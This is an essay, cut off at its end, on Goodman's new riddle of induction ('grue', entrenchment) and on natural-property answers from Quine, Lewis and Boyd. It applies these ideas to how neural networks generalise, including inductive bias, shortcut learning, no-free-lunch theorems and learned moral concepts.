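# Goodman's New Riddle of Induction and the Projectibility of Machine-Learned Predicates

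## The new riddle of induction and how a trained network meets it

The new riddle of induction is a problem in the philosophy of science about generalising from experience. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman (1906–1998) gave it its best-known form in the mid-1950s in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*. Any set of observations fits countless general statements that disagree about unobserved cases. Goodman asked why people rightly extend some of these statements to new cases and not others, and argued that logical form alone cannot answer this. He had science and everyday reasoning in mind, but engineers who train a neural network on examples face the same problem. The network must return an answer for inputs outside those examples, and the examples don't determine what that answer should be.

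### Hume's problem and Goodman's

David Hume raised the older problem of induction in the eighteenth century. The fact that bread has always nourished us does not imply that the next loaf will. Appealing to nature's regularity so far does not help, because that also infers the future from the past. Hume concluded that no argument can justify induction, and that people expect the future to resemble the past out of habit. Goodman thought this was more or less right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014), he held that deduction is no better off, because people defend a rule of logic by its fit with the particular inferences they accept, adjust whichever seems weaker when the two conflict, and have no deeper justification to offer. On this view, the philosopher's remaining job is to describe the rules of good inductive practice.

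Finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity supports the claim that all copper does, but finding that one man in this room is a third son gives no support to the claim that all men in this room are third sons. The two generalisations have the same grammar, so something other than grammar must explain the difference.

Goodman's example uses the predicate *grue*, which he defined relative to some future time *t*. A thing is grue if someone examines it before *t* and it is green, or if nobody examines it before *t* and it is blue. Nothing has to change colour to be grue, since a stone that is always blue is grue if nobody examines it before *t*. Suppose that a gemmologist has examined hundreds of emeralds, all before *t*, and found every one green. Every one was also grue. If instances support a generalisation, these observations support "all emeralds are grue" exactly as well as "all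 emeralds are green". But the two generalisations conflict about any emerald first examined after *t*, because such an emerald is grue only if it is blue.

Nobody believes that the next emerald will be blue. Goodman called predicates like "green" projectible, meaning that their observed instances give us reason to expect that they will apply to new cases too. His riddle is to explain why "green" is projectible and "grue" is not.

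### Why "grue" is no worse defined than "green"

Most people first object that "grue" is contrived, because its definition mentions a particular time and joins two unrelated conditions with an "or". The philosopher Rudolf Carnap similarly proposed that induction should use only purely qualitative predicates, whose definitions name no particular time or place.

Goodman replies by inventing a second word, *bleen*. A thing is bleen if someone examines it before *t* and it is blue, or if nobody does and it is green. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic colour words would have to define "green" using a time and an "or": a thing is green if someone examines it before *t* and it is grue, or if nobody does and it is bleen.

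Arithmetic shows that the symmetry is exact. If we consider only green and blue things, we can write colour as one bit (1 for green, 0 for blue) and time as another (0 for things examined before *t*, 1 for the rest).

| Colour | Time | Grue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (green) | 0 (examined before *t*) | 1 |
| 0 (blue) | 0 (examined before *t*) | 0 |
| 1 (green) | 1 (not examined before *t*) | 0 |
| 0 (blue) | 1 (not examined before *t*) | 1 |

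The last column is the exclusive-or (⊕) of the other two, which is 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1. So grue = green ⊕ time. Any bit combined with itself this way gives 0, and any bit combined with 0 is unchanged, so grue ⊕ time = green ⊕ time ⊕ time = green ⊕ 0 = green. The same formula defines grue from green and green from grue, so someone who saw only the two formulas could not tell which predicate was artificial.

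In *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, the philosopher of science John Norton (2004) argues that this symmetry is the only new thing in the new riddle. Philosophers already knew that patterns can continue in many ways. Goodman added a general argument that no account of induction can choose among the continuations, because "grue" has a matching formal virtue for every one that "green" has. Norton then argues that the symmetry rarely holds outside contrived examples. Ordinarily, further facts about emeralds and colours distinguish the two predicates, and an account of induction may use them. If someone rewrote all of science in grue-like terms, so that no such facts remained, the two descriptions might well be the same facts in two notations, much as physicists can describe one process from two frames of reference.

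This is a good objection to the claim that *every* account of induction must fail. But the simplest account, on which instances of any predicate support its extension to new cases, still fails. A network that learns only from labelled examples is closer to that account than a gemmologist is, because the gemmologist knows some chemistry. Anything that might lead the network to favour "green" over "grue" has to come from its data or its design.

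### How a network comes to have a predicate

A neural network that sorts images or sentences is a large mathematical function that takes an input encoded as numbers and computes an output, such as "cat" or "not cat". Adjustable numbers called weights, often billions of them, determine which function it is. To train the network, engineers repeatedly run labelled examples through it, measure how far its outputs are from the labels, and shift each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Then they test it on labelled examples they held back. A high test score means that the network generalises, at least to examples of the same sort.

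A network that has learned a predicate sorts inputs by some rule. The rule covers every input the network can take, because the function it computes has a value for each of them. A person who has recorded many green emeralds may decline to guess the colour of the next one, but a trained network always returns an output.

Suppose engineers train a very small network on gemstones, with the colour bit and the time bit as its inputs and the label 1 for every green stone. All their examples come from before *t*, so the time bit is always 0. The rules "green" and "grue" both fit the training data perfectly, and both also pass the test perfectly if the test examples come from before *t*. The network's output for a stone from after *t* depends on the weight attached to the time bit. In the simplest form of training, that weight never changes, because the correction to a weight is proportional to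 the input it multiplies, and here that input is always 0. Green stones from after *t* therefore get the output 1 if the weight started at zero and 0 if it started strongly negative.

The starting weight is a small instance of inductive bias, which is whatever leads a learner to one rule over others that fit the same training data. In real networks, its sources include the layout of the network, the training procedure and the starting weights. *How to Shift Bias*, an older paper on machine learning, counts the language in which a learner expresses its concepts as part of its bias, which is very close to Goodman's diagnosis. If the engineers had given the network a grue bit instead of a colour bit and kept the time bit, a starting weight of zero would have produced the rule "grue".

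### When conditions change

Learning theory does offer guarantees, and it is instructive to see why they do not help here. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, sets out a basic theorem due to the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. Suppose that the true rule belongs to a known, finite class *H* of candidate rules, and that the examples are independent random draws from some distribution. Then

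*m* = (1/ε) ln(|*H*|/δ)

examples are enough to make it at least 1 − δ probable that every candidate that fits them all is right on at least a fraction 1 − ε of future cases. With a thousand candidates, an error rate of 5% and a 1% risk of failure, about 230 examples suffice.

The theorem assumes that future cases come from the same distribution as the examples. Aaronson regards this as its most serious drawback. He writes that the theorem describes a student who crams for an exam with last year's questions, but not a scientist who predicts something unlike anything yet seen. Goodman's riddle concerns predictions that the theorem doesn't cover. If every draw comes from before *t*, "grue" and "green" are equally accurate on the distribution, so by the theorem's standard the gemmologist would do equally well with either.

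In machine learning, a distribution shift is a difference between the conditions during training and the conditions after it. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label before the shift but fails after it. If ships in the training photographs nearly always appear on water, a network could score well by detecting water, but it would then misclassify a ship in dry dock. Local texture is a documented shortcut for convolutional networks, a standard design for images. These networks tend to rely on texture more than on overall shape, as *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) notes, and their predictions become brittle when the style of the images changes.

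There is no agreed formal definition of a shortcut, according to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026). *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) gives one precise version, which splits the input into a core feature and a spurious one. During training, the spurious feature carries information about the label that the core feature lacks, but after training it carries none. Water would fit this definition if the hulls in the photographs were often hard to make out. The definition does not cover cases where the core feature completely determines the label during training, because the spurious feature then has nothing to add. The emeralds are such a case, so the looser definition of a shortcut, as a feature that predicts the label now but fails later, is more useful for them.

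Shortcuts and grue-like predicates are easy to confuse, but they are different problems. Success on the examples rules out neither. "Contains water" is an ordinary predicate that is the wrong one for finding ships, while "grue" fits the cases seen but groups things with no common nature. A remedy for one may not work for the other.

### No free lunch

In the 1990s David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved a family of results known as the no-free-lunch theorem. According to these results, every learning algorithm has the same score on inputs outside the training data, averaged over all possible labellings of the inputs with each weighted equally. With two labels that score is one half, the same as a coin toss.

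Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, imagine someone who wants to predict whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty from three yes-or-no facts: whether it is hot, whether it is bright in colour and whether it smells. That makes eight kinds of bowl. If the learner knows whether five of these kinds are tasty, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to label the other three as tasty or not, and all of them agree with everything the learner has seen.

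Whatever method the learner uses, it makes some prediction for the three remaining bowls. Of the eight possible truths, one matches that prediction on all three bowls, three match it on two, three match it on one, and one matches it on none. That gives 3 + 6 + 3 + 0 = 12 correct answers out of 24, regardless of the prediction. A learner that sees five tasty bowls and concludes that the rest must be foul therefore has the same average as one that expects more tasty bowls. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) shows by the same kind of counting that, in general, *k* labels, *n* inputs and *m* observations leave *k*ⁿ⁻ᵐ possible rules, split evenly over the possible labels of any unseen input.

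Experience with earlier problems can refine a learner's bias, but it cannot supply the first one. Ebtekar and colleagues show that the counting argument applies to a series of problems as well as to a single one. If each past problem revealed a complete labelling of eight bowls, the next problem could still have any of the 256 possible labellings, and each would be consistent with equally many continuations of the series. Goodman's own answer to his riddle also relies on past experience, in the form of the predicates that people have habitually used in predictions, though he offered it as an account of how people choose predicates and not as proof that they choose well.

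Computer scientists usually present the theorem as a version of Hume's problem. Lauc (2018), in *How Gruesome are the No-free-lunch Theorems for Machine Learning?*, argues that it is a version of Goodman's, because it shows that the data support too much, not that a learner can extract nothing from them. Lauc's main evidence is the way the proof works. For any concept *C* that a learner gets right on new cases, there is a bent concept *C′* that agrees with *C* on all the training data and reverses it everywhere else. The learner sees the same data in both cases and makes the same predictions, so whatever it gains on *C* it loses on *C′*. In the notation used above for emeralds, *C′* is *C* ⊕ unseen, which is grue with "outside the training data" in place of "not examined before *t*".

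The two constructions match very closely, and Lauc seems right that Goodman is the better ancestor. Lauc also admits differences, chiefly that the theorem covers all concepts at once while Goodman built one example. A more serious limit is that the theorem averages over all labellings with equal weight, which assumes that the unseen cases have nothing to do with the seen ones. Sterkenburg and Grünwald, following earlier critics, object that this amounts to assuming a world in which learning is impossible, where it is no surprise that all learners do equally badly. Goodman took it for granted that some projections are sound and asked what marks them out, a question the theorem leaves out because it treats every extrapolation equally. Sterkenburg and Grünwald do accept a weaker result that doesn't need the equal weights, namely that for any algorithm that works from data alone, there is some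 situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well. So every such algorithm has an inductive bias, and the bias needs a defence that the training data cannot provide.

### A learned moral concept

Now suppose the inputs are short descriptions of acts, which people have labelled "wrong" or "not wrong". A network trained on these examples learns a rule that sorts acts, including acts the labellers never considered. That rule is its learned moral concept, in the same sense that the gemstone network had a learned colour concept. Calling it that does not imply that the network understands morality or cares about it.

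The training labels do not settle whether the learned concept projects to new acts, because they fit several predicates. One tracks what makes acts wrong, if anything does. Another is a shortcut, such as the presence of violent words. A third, which resembles grue, is true of the acts in the training set that people condemn and of the acts outside it that people would approve. All three score perfectly on the examples, so the only direct way to find out which one a network has learned is to test it on acts to which only some of them apply.

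On one common reading, a concept is objective if the facts it tracks are stance-independent, meaning independent of anyone's attitudes, conventions or responses. A concept can project well without being objective in this sense. "Legal tender in France" projects very well, but whether a banknote falls under it is entirely a matter of convention. Similarly, a network might predict human moral verdicts on new cases almost without error and still track nothing beyond those verdicts. Philosophers were debating whether there is anything more to track long before neural networks existed, and one argument in that debate holds that a predicate fit for projection already has all the objectivity that morality needs.

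## Goodman's answer: projectible predicates are the entrenched ones

Goodman answered his riddle by looking at the record of past predictions. People have relied on "green" in a great many predictions and on "grue" in practically none. He called this *entrenchment*, and in the last chapter of *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* he proposed that it makes "green" projectible. Many philosophers have thought this the wrong kind of answer, because the fact that people have always done something is usually a poor reason to keep doing it. Whether this objection is fair depends on what could count as justifying induction, and Goodman had already taken a position on that.

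### Rules and accepted inferences

In the preceding chapter, *The New Riddle of Induction*, Goodman argues that people justify deduction by adjusting rules and accepted inferences to fit each other, and he extends this method to induction. He concedes that it looks "flagrantly circular" but considers the circle virtuous, because the rules and inferences need no justification beyond the agreement between them. John Rawls later named the method *reflective equilibrium* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

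The same chapter gives an example of the method. Suppose a rule for when evidence confirms a hypothesis combines two attractive ideas: a statement confirms any hypothesis that implies it, and whatever confirms a hypothesis also confirms everything that follows from that hypothesis. Now take two unrelated statements, *A* and *B*. "*A* and *B*" implies *A*, so *A* confirms "*A* and *B*". But "*A* and *B*" also implies *B*, so *A* confirms *B*. Every statement then confirms every other, which nobody will accept, so the rule has to change.

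Goodman argues that establishing *A* settles part of "*A* and *B*" but does not make *B* more credible. An observation confirms a generalisation only if it makes the unexamined instances more credible. The philosopher Carl Hempel had therefore proposed a narrower rule, on which (roughly) only instances of a hypothesis confirm it. "Grue" is a counterexample to that rule, and Goodman offers entrenchment as an amendment.

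Goodman therefore wants only rules that separate the predictions people regard as valid from the ones they don't. Dorst (2014), in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, calls this task demarcation and distinguishes it from justification in the usual, stronger sense, which would explain why the accepted predictions deserve acceptance. Goodman thought there was nothing further to explain. But as Dorst points out, it is true but useless to say that the valid predictions are the ones that use projectible predicates. The rules need a test that people can apply without already knowing which predictions are valid, and Goodman thought counting past predictions was such a test.

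### The rules of projection

Goodman's rules apply to hypotheses of the form "all *F* are *G*". A person *actually projects* such a hypothesis by explicitly adopting it after some of its instances have proved true and before checking the rest. When a jeweller predicts that the next emerald will be green, the prediction adds to the record of "green" but not to that of "grue", even though the jeweller could have used the same evidence to predict a grue emerald.

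Goodman sets aside hypotheses that are unsupported, violated or exhausted. At any given time, a hypothesis is *supported* if people have found positive instances of it, *violated* if they have found a counterexample, and *exhausted* if they have already examined every case, so that it has no predictions left to make.

Many of the remaining hypotheses *conflict*, meaning that they have incompatible implications for some case, and Goodman uses entrenchment to choose between them. One hypothesis is better entrenched than another if the predicate in one position (*F* or *G*) has a significantly better record of projection and the predicate in the other position has a record at least as good. A hypothesis *overrides* a conflicting one if it is better entrenched and does not conflict with a hypothesis that is even better entrenched. Without that last condition, a hypothesis could eliminate others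 even when a better entrenched one would eliminate it.

Goodman then has three verdicts:

- A hypothesis is *projectible* if it is supported, unviolated and unexhausted, and something overrides every such hypothesis that conflicts with it.
- A hypothesis is *unprojectible* if it is unsupported, violated or exhausted, or if another hypothesis overrides it.
- A hypothesis is *nonprojectible* if it and a conflicting hypothesis are both supported, unviolated and unexhausted, and nothing overrides either of them.

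Before *t*, the hypothesis "all emeralds are grue" is supported because every emerald examined so far is grue, unviolated because none has failed to be grue, and unexhausted because some emeralds remain unexamined. "All emeralds are green" meets the same conditions equally well, but the two hypotheses conflict over any emerald first examined after *t*. Since both use the word "emerald", they differ in entrenchment only through "grue" and "green", and "green" has by far the longer record of past projection. No better entrenched hypothesis conflicts with "all emeralds are green", so it overrides "all emeralds are grue", which is therefore unprojectible.

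The same problem can arise with the subject of a hypothesis. Goodman made up the word "emeruby" for emeralds examined before *t* and rubies not examined before *t*. Every emeruby examined so far has been green, but "all emerubies are green" implies that future rubies will be green too, which conflicts with "all rubies are red". "Red" is about as well entrenched as "green", but "ruby" is far better entrenched than "emeruby", so entrenchment again favors the ordinary hypothesis.

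Goodman calls two hypotheses nonprojectible when they conflict and neither is better entrenched than the other. Suppose that every patient given a certain drug has recovered and that every patient with a certain complication has died, but no patient has yet had both the drug and the complication. The two generalisations give conflicting predictions for the first patient who has both. If their predicates are equally well entrenched, Goodman's rules allow neither prediction and the doctor has to wait for more evidence, which seems right.

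### Classes, inheritance and bags of marbles

Goodman attributes entrenchment to the class of things that a word picks out, so all words for the same class share one record. Otherwise, someone could give "grue" a good record by calling grue things "green". Predictions that French speakers have made with "vert" count towards "green", and a new technical term for an old class is, from its first use, as entrenched as the old term. Familiarity alone does not entrench a word. Philosophers have made "grue" familiar, but they have not used it to predict the colour of any stones.

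Goodman's rule favours old predicates but still leaves room for the new ones that science constantly needs. Poor entrenchment only harms a hypothesis that conflicts with a better entrenched one, so it doesn't count against a new predicate where nobody has made rival predictions. New predicates can also inherit entrenchment. Goodman calls one predicate a *parent* of another if it applies to the class that the other picks out. "Bagful of marbles" applies to the contents of a particular bag taken as a whole, so it is a parent of "marble in this bag". Even if nobody has made a prediction about the marbles in this bag, people have made predictions about bagfuls of marbles, so the new predicate inherits some entrenchment from its parent.

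Parent predicates also explain how evidence from elsewhere can strengthen a prediction. Suppose someone empties several bags from a stack and finds that the marbles in each bag are all one colour, though the colour varies from bag to bag. After drawing a single red marble from the next bag, they can reasonably expect the rest of that bag to be red. If the earlier bags had held mixed colours, one red marble would have been very weak evidence about the rest. The uniform bags support a more general hypothesis, that every bagful in the stack is uniform in colour. Goodman calls this an *overhypothesis* of "all the marbles in this bag are red", because "bagful in the stack" is a parent of "marble in this bag" and "uniform in colour" is a parent of "red". The three verdicts only determine whether a hypothesis is admitted or excluded, while a well-supported overhypothesis makes an admitted hypothesis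 more projectible.

Gerrymandered overhypotheses are as easy to invent as gerrymandered hypotheses. Goodman's example was "bagleet", a word that applies to naval fleets and to the bag in question. If each observed fleet is uniform in colour, these fleets support "every bagleet is uniform in colour", and naval observations would then strengthen a prediction about marbles. Goodman again answers that "bagleet" is badly entrenched, so his account depends on entrenchment at every level of generality.

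### Luck and the lack of a guarantee

Goodman anticipated the complaint that his account makes it seem remarkably fortunate that people have habitually used just the predicates that are fit for use. He replied that people came to judge "green" projectible because they had habitually projected it, rather than projecting it because they had first recognised that it was projectible. The well entrenched predicates, he wrote, have "thereby become the right ones". Goodman (1984) still held this view three decades later, when he wrote that the rightness of a way of sorting things "derives from rather than underlies entrenchment". He thought the distinction between valid and invalid inductions did not depend on why some categories and not others had become entrenched.

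A critic who asks about luck may instead be asking why predictions with well entrenched predicates should come *true*. Goodman answers that nobody knows that they will. When *t* arrives, the emeralds may turn out to be grue. A prediction is valid if it follows the rules on the evidence available, and a valid induction can lead from true premises to a false conclusion. His theory therefore does not guarantee that predictions will be true, or even probably true, and he did not think any theory of induction could.

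This reply will satisfy people who already agree that validity is a matter of fit with practice. Others will want to know why "green" became entrenched. An obvious explanation is that versions of "grue" with earlier dates would have failed. Anyone who had projected a version that switched in 1900 would have wrongly expected blue emeralds in 1901. So the entrenchment of "green" looks like more than a linguistic accident. But this track record only covers dates that have passed. Extending it to a future *t* means inferring that predicates with future dates will fail as those with past dates did, and that inference is itself an induction with grue-like alternatives. Goodman could accept the explanation as an account of how "green" became entrenched while denying that the validity of anyone's predictions rests on it.

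### Objections and replies

The first sustained criticism of the theory was about its details. In *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* (1965), Howard Kahane offered counterexamples to the theory as a whole and to particular parts essential to it. Goodman had at first stated the theory as separate rules for eliminating hypotheses, and Kahane later debated these rules with the philosopher Robert Ackermann. As Ackermann reports in *Conflict and Decision* (1967), Kahane thought that nobody could clarify the notion of conflict that the first rule needs, and that both proposed revisions of the second rule were too strong.

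The worry about conflict is serious. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" do not contradict each other, because both would be true if all emeralds were green and people examined every one before *t*. They conflict only on the assumption that some emerald will not be examined before *t*, which is itself a prediction. If any assumption is allowed, a hypothesis can conflict with hypotheses about almost anything. "All swans are white" conflicts with "all the birds on the north pond are black" if one assumes that an unexamined swan is on the pond. When such a rival is equally well entrenched, the hypothesis is nonprojectible, and too many ties would leave people able to predict very little.

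In 1970, Goodman, Robert Schwartz and Israel Scheffler replaced the theory's separate elimination rules with the single notion of overriding. This removed one of the features Kahane had criticized, though the theory still depends on conflict between hypotheses. Andrzej Zabludowski then attacked the theory in several papers from 1974 to 1982, and Goodman and Joseph Ullian replied. Creath (1978), in *A Query on Entrenchment*, raised a further obstacle to applying the theory but granted that Goodman and his associates had defended it ingeniously. These objections should not trouble Goodman much in principle, because on his view a counterexample to a rule is a reason to amend the rule, and the proposal would fail only if no version of it fitted the predictions that people accept.

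Other philosophers looked for a criterion that would make entrenchment unnecessary. Stephen Barker and Peter Achinstein suggested in 1960 that a projectible predicate is one that a single picture can represent. A painter needs only one pigment to show green things, but two to show grue things both before and after *t*. Goodman replied that a painter could represent grue in a single picture by adopting black and white cross-hatching as its sign. Barker and Achinstein could reject this only by appealing to customary ways of representing things, and entrenchment is a measure of custom. Dorst sees this reply as an example of a general strategy against rival criteria, which is to find an unusual interpretation on which "grue" passes the test and then argue that only tradition rules it out.

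The strategy is less convincing when the rival criterion concerns emeralds and not pictures. Frank Jackson proposed in 1975 that people should refuse to project a predicate if they know that the examined things would have lacked it under different conditions. An emerald examined before *t* would still have been green if nobody had examined it by then, but it would not have been grue. This argument relies on the fact that examining emeralds does not affect their colour. Goodman could answer that people only know this fact through earlier inductions, which they made with words like "green". But that reply shows only that people relied on entrenched predicates to discover the fact. The fact could still be a separate reason to project "green" and not "grue".

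Dorst's own criticism starts from the rule that entrenchment belongs to classes. To count how often people have projected the class of green things, one has to know that they used the word "green" to pick out that class. But everything that people examined and correctly called green before *t* was also grue. Dorst compares this with a puzzle that Saul Kripke found in Ludwig Wittgenstein's work. Suppose that someone has only ever added numbers below 57. Their past use of "plus" fits addition, but it fits equally well a function called "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. It is hard to say what fact about the person's past shows that they meant plus rather than quus. Dorst concludes that facts about entrenchment are no more accessible than facts about which classes matter in nature. If so, Goodman's criterion loses the main advantage he claimed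 for it, that anyone could check it by counting. A defender can reply that historians have to translate old uses of "green" into some language and naturally use their own, in which "green" means green. This works in practice, but it assumes the word's present meaning, and Kripke's puzzle applies to present meanings too.

### Entrenchment in a trained network

Many modern networks learn first from a large, broad body of data (*pretraining*) and then from a narrower set of chosen examples (*fine-tuning*). In Goodman's terms, pretraining stands in for the record of past projections, and fine-tuning introduces a new predicate.

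A language model's pretraining resembles the process by which predicates become entrenched. The model predicts each next word in an enormous quantity of text, and the actual word is then used to correct it. Patterns of internal activity that respond to some property of the text, which engineers call features, become stronger if they improve many different predictions. Suppose that engineers then fine-tune the model on a few hundred acts that people have labelled "wrong" or "not wrong". Countless rules fit those labels. If training history works as entrenchment does, the model will tend to settle on a rule it can build from features that pretraining has already strengthened, much as a new predicate inherits entrenchment from its parent predicates. A rule that reversed its verdicts on all acts outside the training set would also fit the labels, but the model's history would eliminate it, because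 the rule would need a feature that marks which acts are in the set, and pretraining gave the model little use for one.

Overhypotheses also have a counterpart in networks. If a network has learned many sorting tasks in which the label depended on what a sentence meant and never on its punctuation, its weights may favour meaning from the start of the next task, so it needs fewer examples. Goodman's theory also suggests that two networks with the same design and fine-tuning examples, but different pretraining, should sometimes sort new inputs differently. Engineers can test this by pretraining a second network, although nobody can run the equivalent test on English by replaying its history with "grue" in place of "green".

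The reading fails in several places, however. Goodman's record is public and permanent, if one sets Dorst's doubts aside. People cannot undo a prediction they have made, and a historian could in principle count it. A network keeps no explicit record of what it has predicted, only its current weights. Two different histories might have produced the same weights, and further training can undo the effects of earlier training. Engineers may keep the training data, but they cannot tell from how often a word occurs there how strongly any feature will influence the next rule.

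Goodman also tied entrenchment to the use of language. In his sense, people project a hypothesis when they openly adopt it and can state it, and the features inside a network are not words in anyone's language. Language models are a partial exception, because their training text contains much of the record of human projections. That text uses "green" in many ordinary predictions, whereas "grue" appears mostly in philosophy. Such a model might reproduce human entrenchment without having any of its own. A network trained only on photographs gets much less of that record, mainly through the categories that people chose as labels.

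Another difference is that in Goodman's theory, predicates that apply to the same things share all their entrenchment. Two features in a network can respond to exactly the same inputs and still have separate weights, so strengthening one does not strengthen the other. How engineers encode the input also matters, as it did for the small gemstone network. Finally, an ordinary classifier produces an output for every input, while Goodman's rules can end in a tie and license no prediction.

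The most important difference is that, for Goodman, a community's past practice sets the standard of valid prediction, whereas a network's training history only helps to cause its outputs. On his view, a community's well-entrenched predicates are the right ones for it to use. But if pretraining led a network to sort future rubies with emeralds, its engineers would regard this as a fault and retrain it. Machine learning does involve adjusting rules and accepted inferences to each other, but the people who build and test the network do the adjusting, and they judge its outputs by predicates already entrenched among themselves.

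## The answer from natural properties: Quine, Lewis and Boyd

Many philosophers think that Goodman had the explanation backwards. In their view, people came to rely on "green" because green things really are alike, and the predicate would have been projectible even if nobody had ever used it. W. V. Quine developed this answer starting from people's inborn sense of similarity, David Lewis from the metaphysics of properties, and Richard Boyd from the practice of science. If they are right, whether a network's learned predicate is projectible depends on what the predicate tracks, however the network acquired it.

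### Quine's sense of similarity

The American philosopher Quine answered the riddle in his essay "Natural Kinds" (1969). He proposed that a projectible predicate is true of all and only the things of some kind, and that the members of a kind are similar to one another. Two green emeralds are alike in colour, but two grue emeralds may not be, since one may be green and the other blue.

Quine applied the same idea to a puzzle of Hempel's. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens", and a green leaf is an instance of the second statement. If instances confirm generalisations, the leaf should also confirm that all ravens are black. Quine replied that "raven" and "black" are projectible but "non-raven" and "non-black" are not, since the things that aren't ravens have little in common.

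This answer needs an account of similarity. Quine thought logic could not supply one, so he turned to psychology and biology. A child who learns the word "yellow" from a few examples must already find some things more alike than others, or the child could not learn from them. In a passage reproduced in *Evolution Quotes* (2012), on the blog Evolving Thoughts, Quine calls this sense of similarity an animal endowment and attributes its fit with the regularities of nature to natural selection. Animals that grouped things badly would have formed bad expectations and left fewer descendants. The sense changes as a person grows up, and scientists eventually develop theoretical standards of similarity, such as those by which biologists group whales with mammals even though they look like fish.

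Natural selection can't answer Goodman on its own, because it acts only on past success, and a grue-like sense of similarity would have succeeded equally well so far if *t* is still in the future. Quine accepted that he was using science, which depends on induction, to explain why induction works. He thought philosophers have no standpoint outside science from which to do better. So he explains why people expect green emeralds, but gives someone who doubts that the next one will be green no new reason to believe it.

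### Lewis's natural properties

In *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, Lewis (1983) begins by counting any class of actual or possible things as a property. The green things form such a class, and so do the grue things. Properties in this sense, he wrote, "carve reality at the joints -- and everywhere else as well". Any two things share infinitely many of them and differ in infinitely many others, whether the two are perfect duplicates or utterly unlike.

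Lewis therefore singled out a small minority of properties as *natural*. Things that share a natural property really resemble each other, and natural properties are the ones relevant to what things can cause. A few are *perfectly natural*, and physics aims to list them. Negative charge may be one. Dorr and Hawthorne, in *Naturalness*, contrast it with the property of being either negatively charged or part of a spoon, which Lewis would count as much less natural. Lewis later proposed a rough measure of the degrees in between, by which a property is less natural the longer its definition in perfectly natural terms has to be.

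The measure breaks the symmetry between "green" and "grue". Each word has a short definition in terms of the other, so comparing the lengths of their definitions is meaningless without a fixed starting vocabulary. Lewis starts from the perfectly natural properties. "Green" already needs a long definition in those terms, because surfaces of very different make-up look green. But the obvious definition of "grue" includes definitions of both green and blue, plus a date and an "or". Unless "grue" has some much shorter definition, it is less natural than "green".

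Green and grue also differ under Lewis's account of duplication, on which two things are duplicates if they have exactly the same perfectly natural properties. Suppose that two green emeralds are duplicates, and that a jeweller examines only one of them before *t*. Only the examined emerald is grue, although nothing in the stones themselves distinguishes them. This difference can't fully answer the riddle, since some properties that depend on a thing's surroundings, such as being legal tender, project well.

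Lewis also needed natural properties for his theory of laws. He held that the laws of nature are the regularities in whichever true description of the world best combines simplicity with informativeness. But a description can look simple merely because of its vocabulary. For any complicated theory, we can define a predicate *F* that applies to everything in worlds where the theory is true and to nothing in other worlds. "Everything is *F*" is then as informative as the theory and very short. Lewis ruled this out by requiring that candidate descriptions use predicates for perfectly natural properties.

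Lewis made a similar point about thought. A jeweller's behaviour before *t* fits the belief that emeralds are green. It also fits the belief that they are grue, given suitable adjustments to the jeweller's other beliefs and desires. Lewis held that a correct interpretation of a person favours beliefs and desires with more natural contents. On this account, a preference for "green" is part of what it is to have a mind that others can interpret.

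### Reference magnetism

The same idea applies to the meaning of words. This application was a response to an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, which Sider (2022) sets out in *Dasgupta's Detonation*. Suppose words get their meanings only from the requirement that certain core sentences come out true. "All cows are mammals" is true if "cow" refers to jelly beans and "mammal" refers to a class that includes all jelly beans. Reassigning enough other words to match can keep every core sentence true. So if the world contains enough objects, any theory consistent with the core sentences is true on some permitted reading, whatever else is true of the world.

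Putnam argued that we cannot rule out such readings by adding a requirement, such as a causal connection between a word and what it refers to. The requirement only adds another sentence to the core, which a further reassignment can make true as well. Lewis rejected the assumption that the truth of core sentences is the only constraint. On his view, a correct interpretation must also assign to predicates properties that are as natural as possible. Philosophers call this *reference magnetism*, but the claim is only about which interpretation counts as correct and does not posit a force that pulls words towards things.

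If Lewis is right, people meant green by "green" because green is more natural than grue. This answers Dorst's worry that their past use of the word fits both properties equally well. Lewis gave the same reply to Kripke's puzzle about "plus" and "quus". To accept this reply, Goodman would have to give up entrenchment as the fundamental explanation, since his record of projections would count in favour of "green" only because green was already the more natural property. "Grue" still means grue, because Goodman defined it explicitly and no more natural property fits his definition.

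### Boyd's property clusters

In *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, Boyd (1991) traces the problem to John Locke, who held that people sort substances into kinds largely as they please. Suppose that every observed sample of a substance has a certain power because of its microscopic structure. This is a reason to expect the same power in the next sample only if that sample has a similar structure. If people drew the boundaries of the substance arbitrarily, they have no reason to think that it does. Boyd points out that even a reasonable guess needs categories whose boundaries are not just human inventions.

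Lewis's scale handles many such categories badly. People make good predictions about tigers, but a definition of "tiger" in fundamental physical terms would be very long. Boyd instead treats many kinds as clusters of properties that causal mechanisms keep together. Tigers tend to share a diet, an anatomy and a pattern of fur, though a particular tiger may lack any one of these. Common descent and interbreeding keep the properties together, so someone who observes a few of them has reason to expect the rest. For Boyd, a predicate is projectible when its category fits the causal structure of the world in this way.

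On this account, scientists discover the definition of a kind rather than stipulate it, and they use what they already know to judge which predicates are projectible. Chemists know, for example, that traces of chromium or vanadium in an emerald absorb red light and make the stone look green. They know of no mechanism that would make a stone's composition depend on when somebody first looks at it.

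The philosopher Ian Hacking objected to extending natural kinds to social categories because people change their behaviour in response to how others classify them, so the boundaries depend partly on the act of classifying. Boyd replied that investigators still have to find out what holds a social kind together and cannot settle it by convention. French banknotes behave alike because courts, banks and shopkeepers treat them alike, and that treatment is also a cause. This explains how "legal tender in France" can project so well while resting on convention. It also means that a property cluster need not be stance-independent, which matters because Boyd counted moral goodness among such clusters.

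### What the view implies for a network

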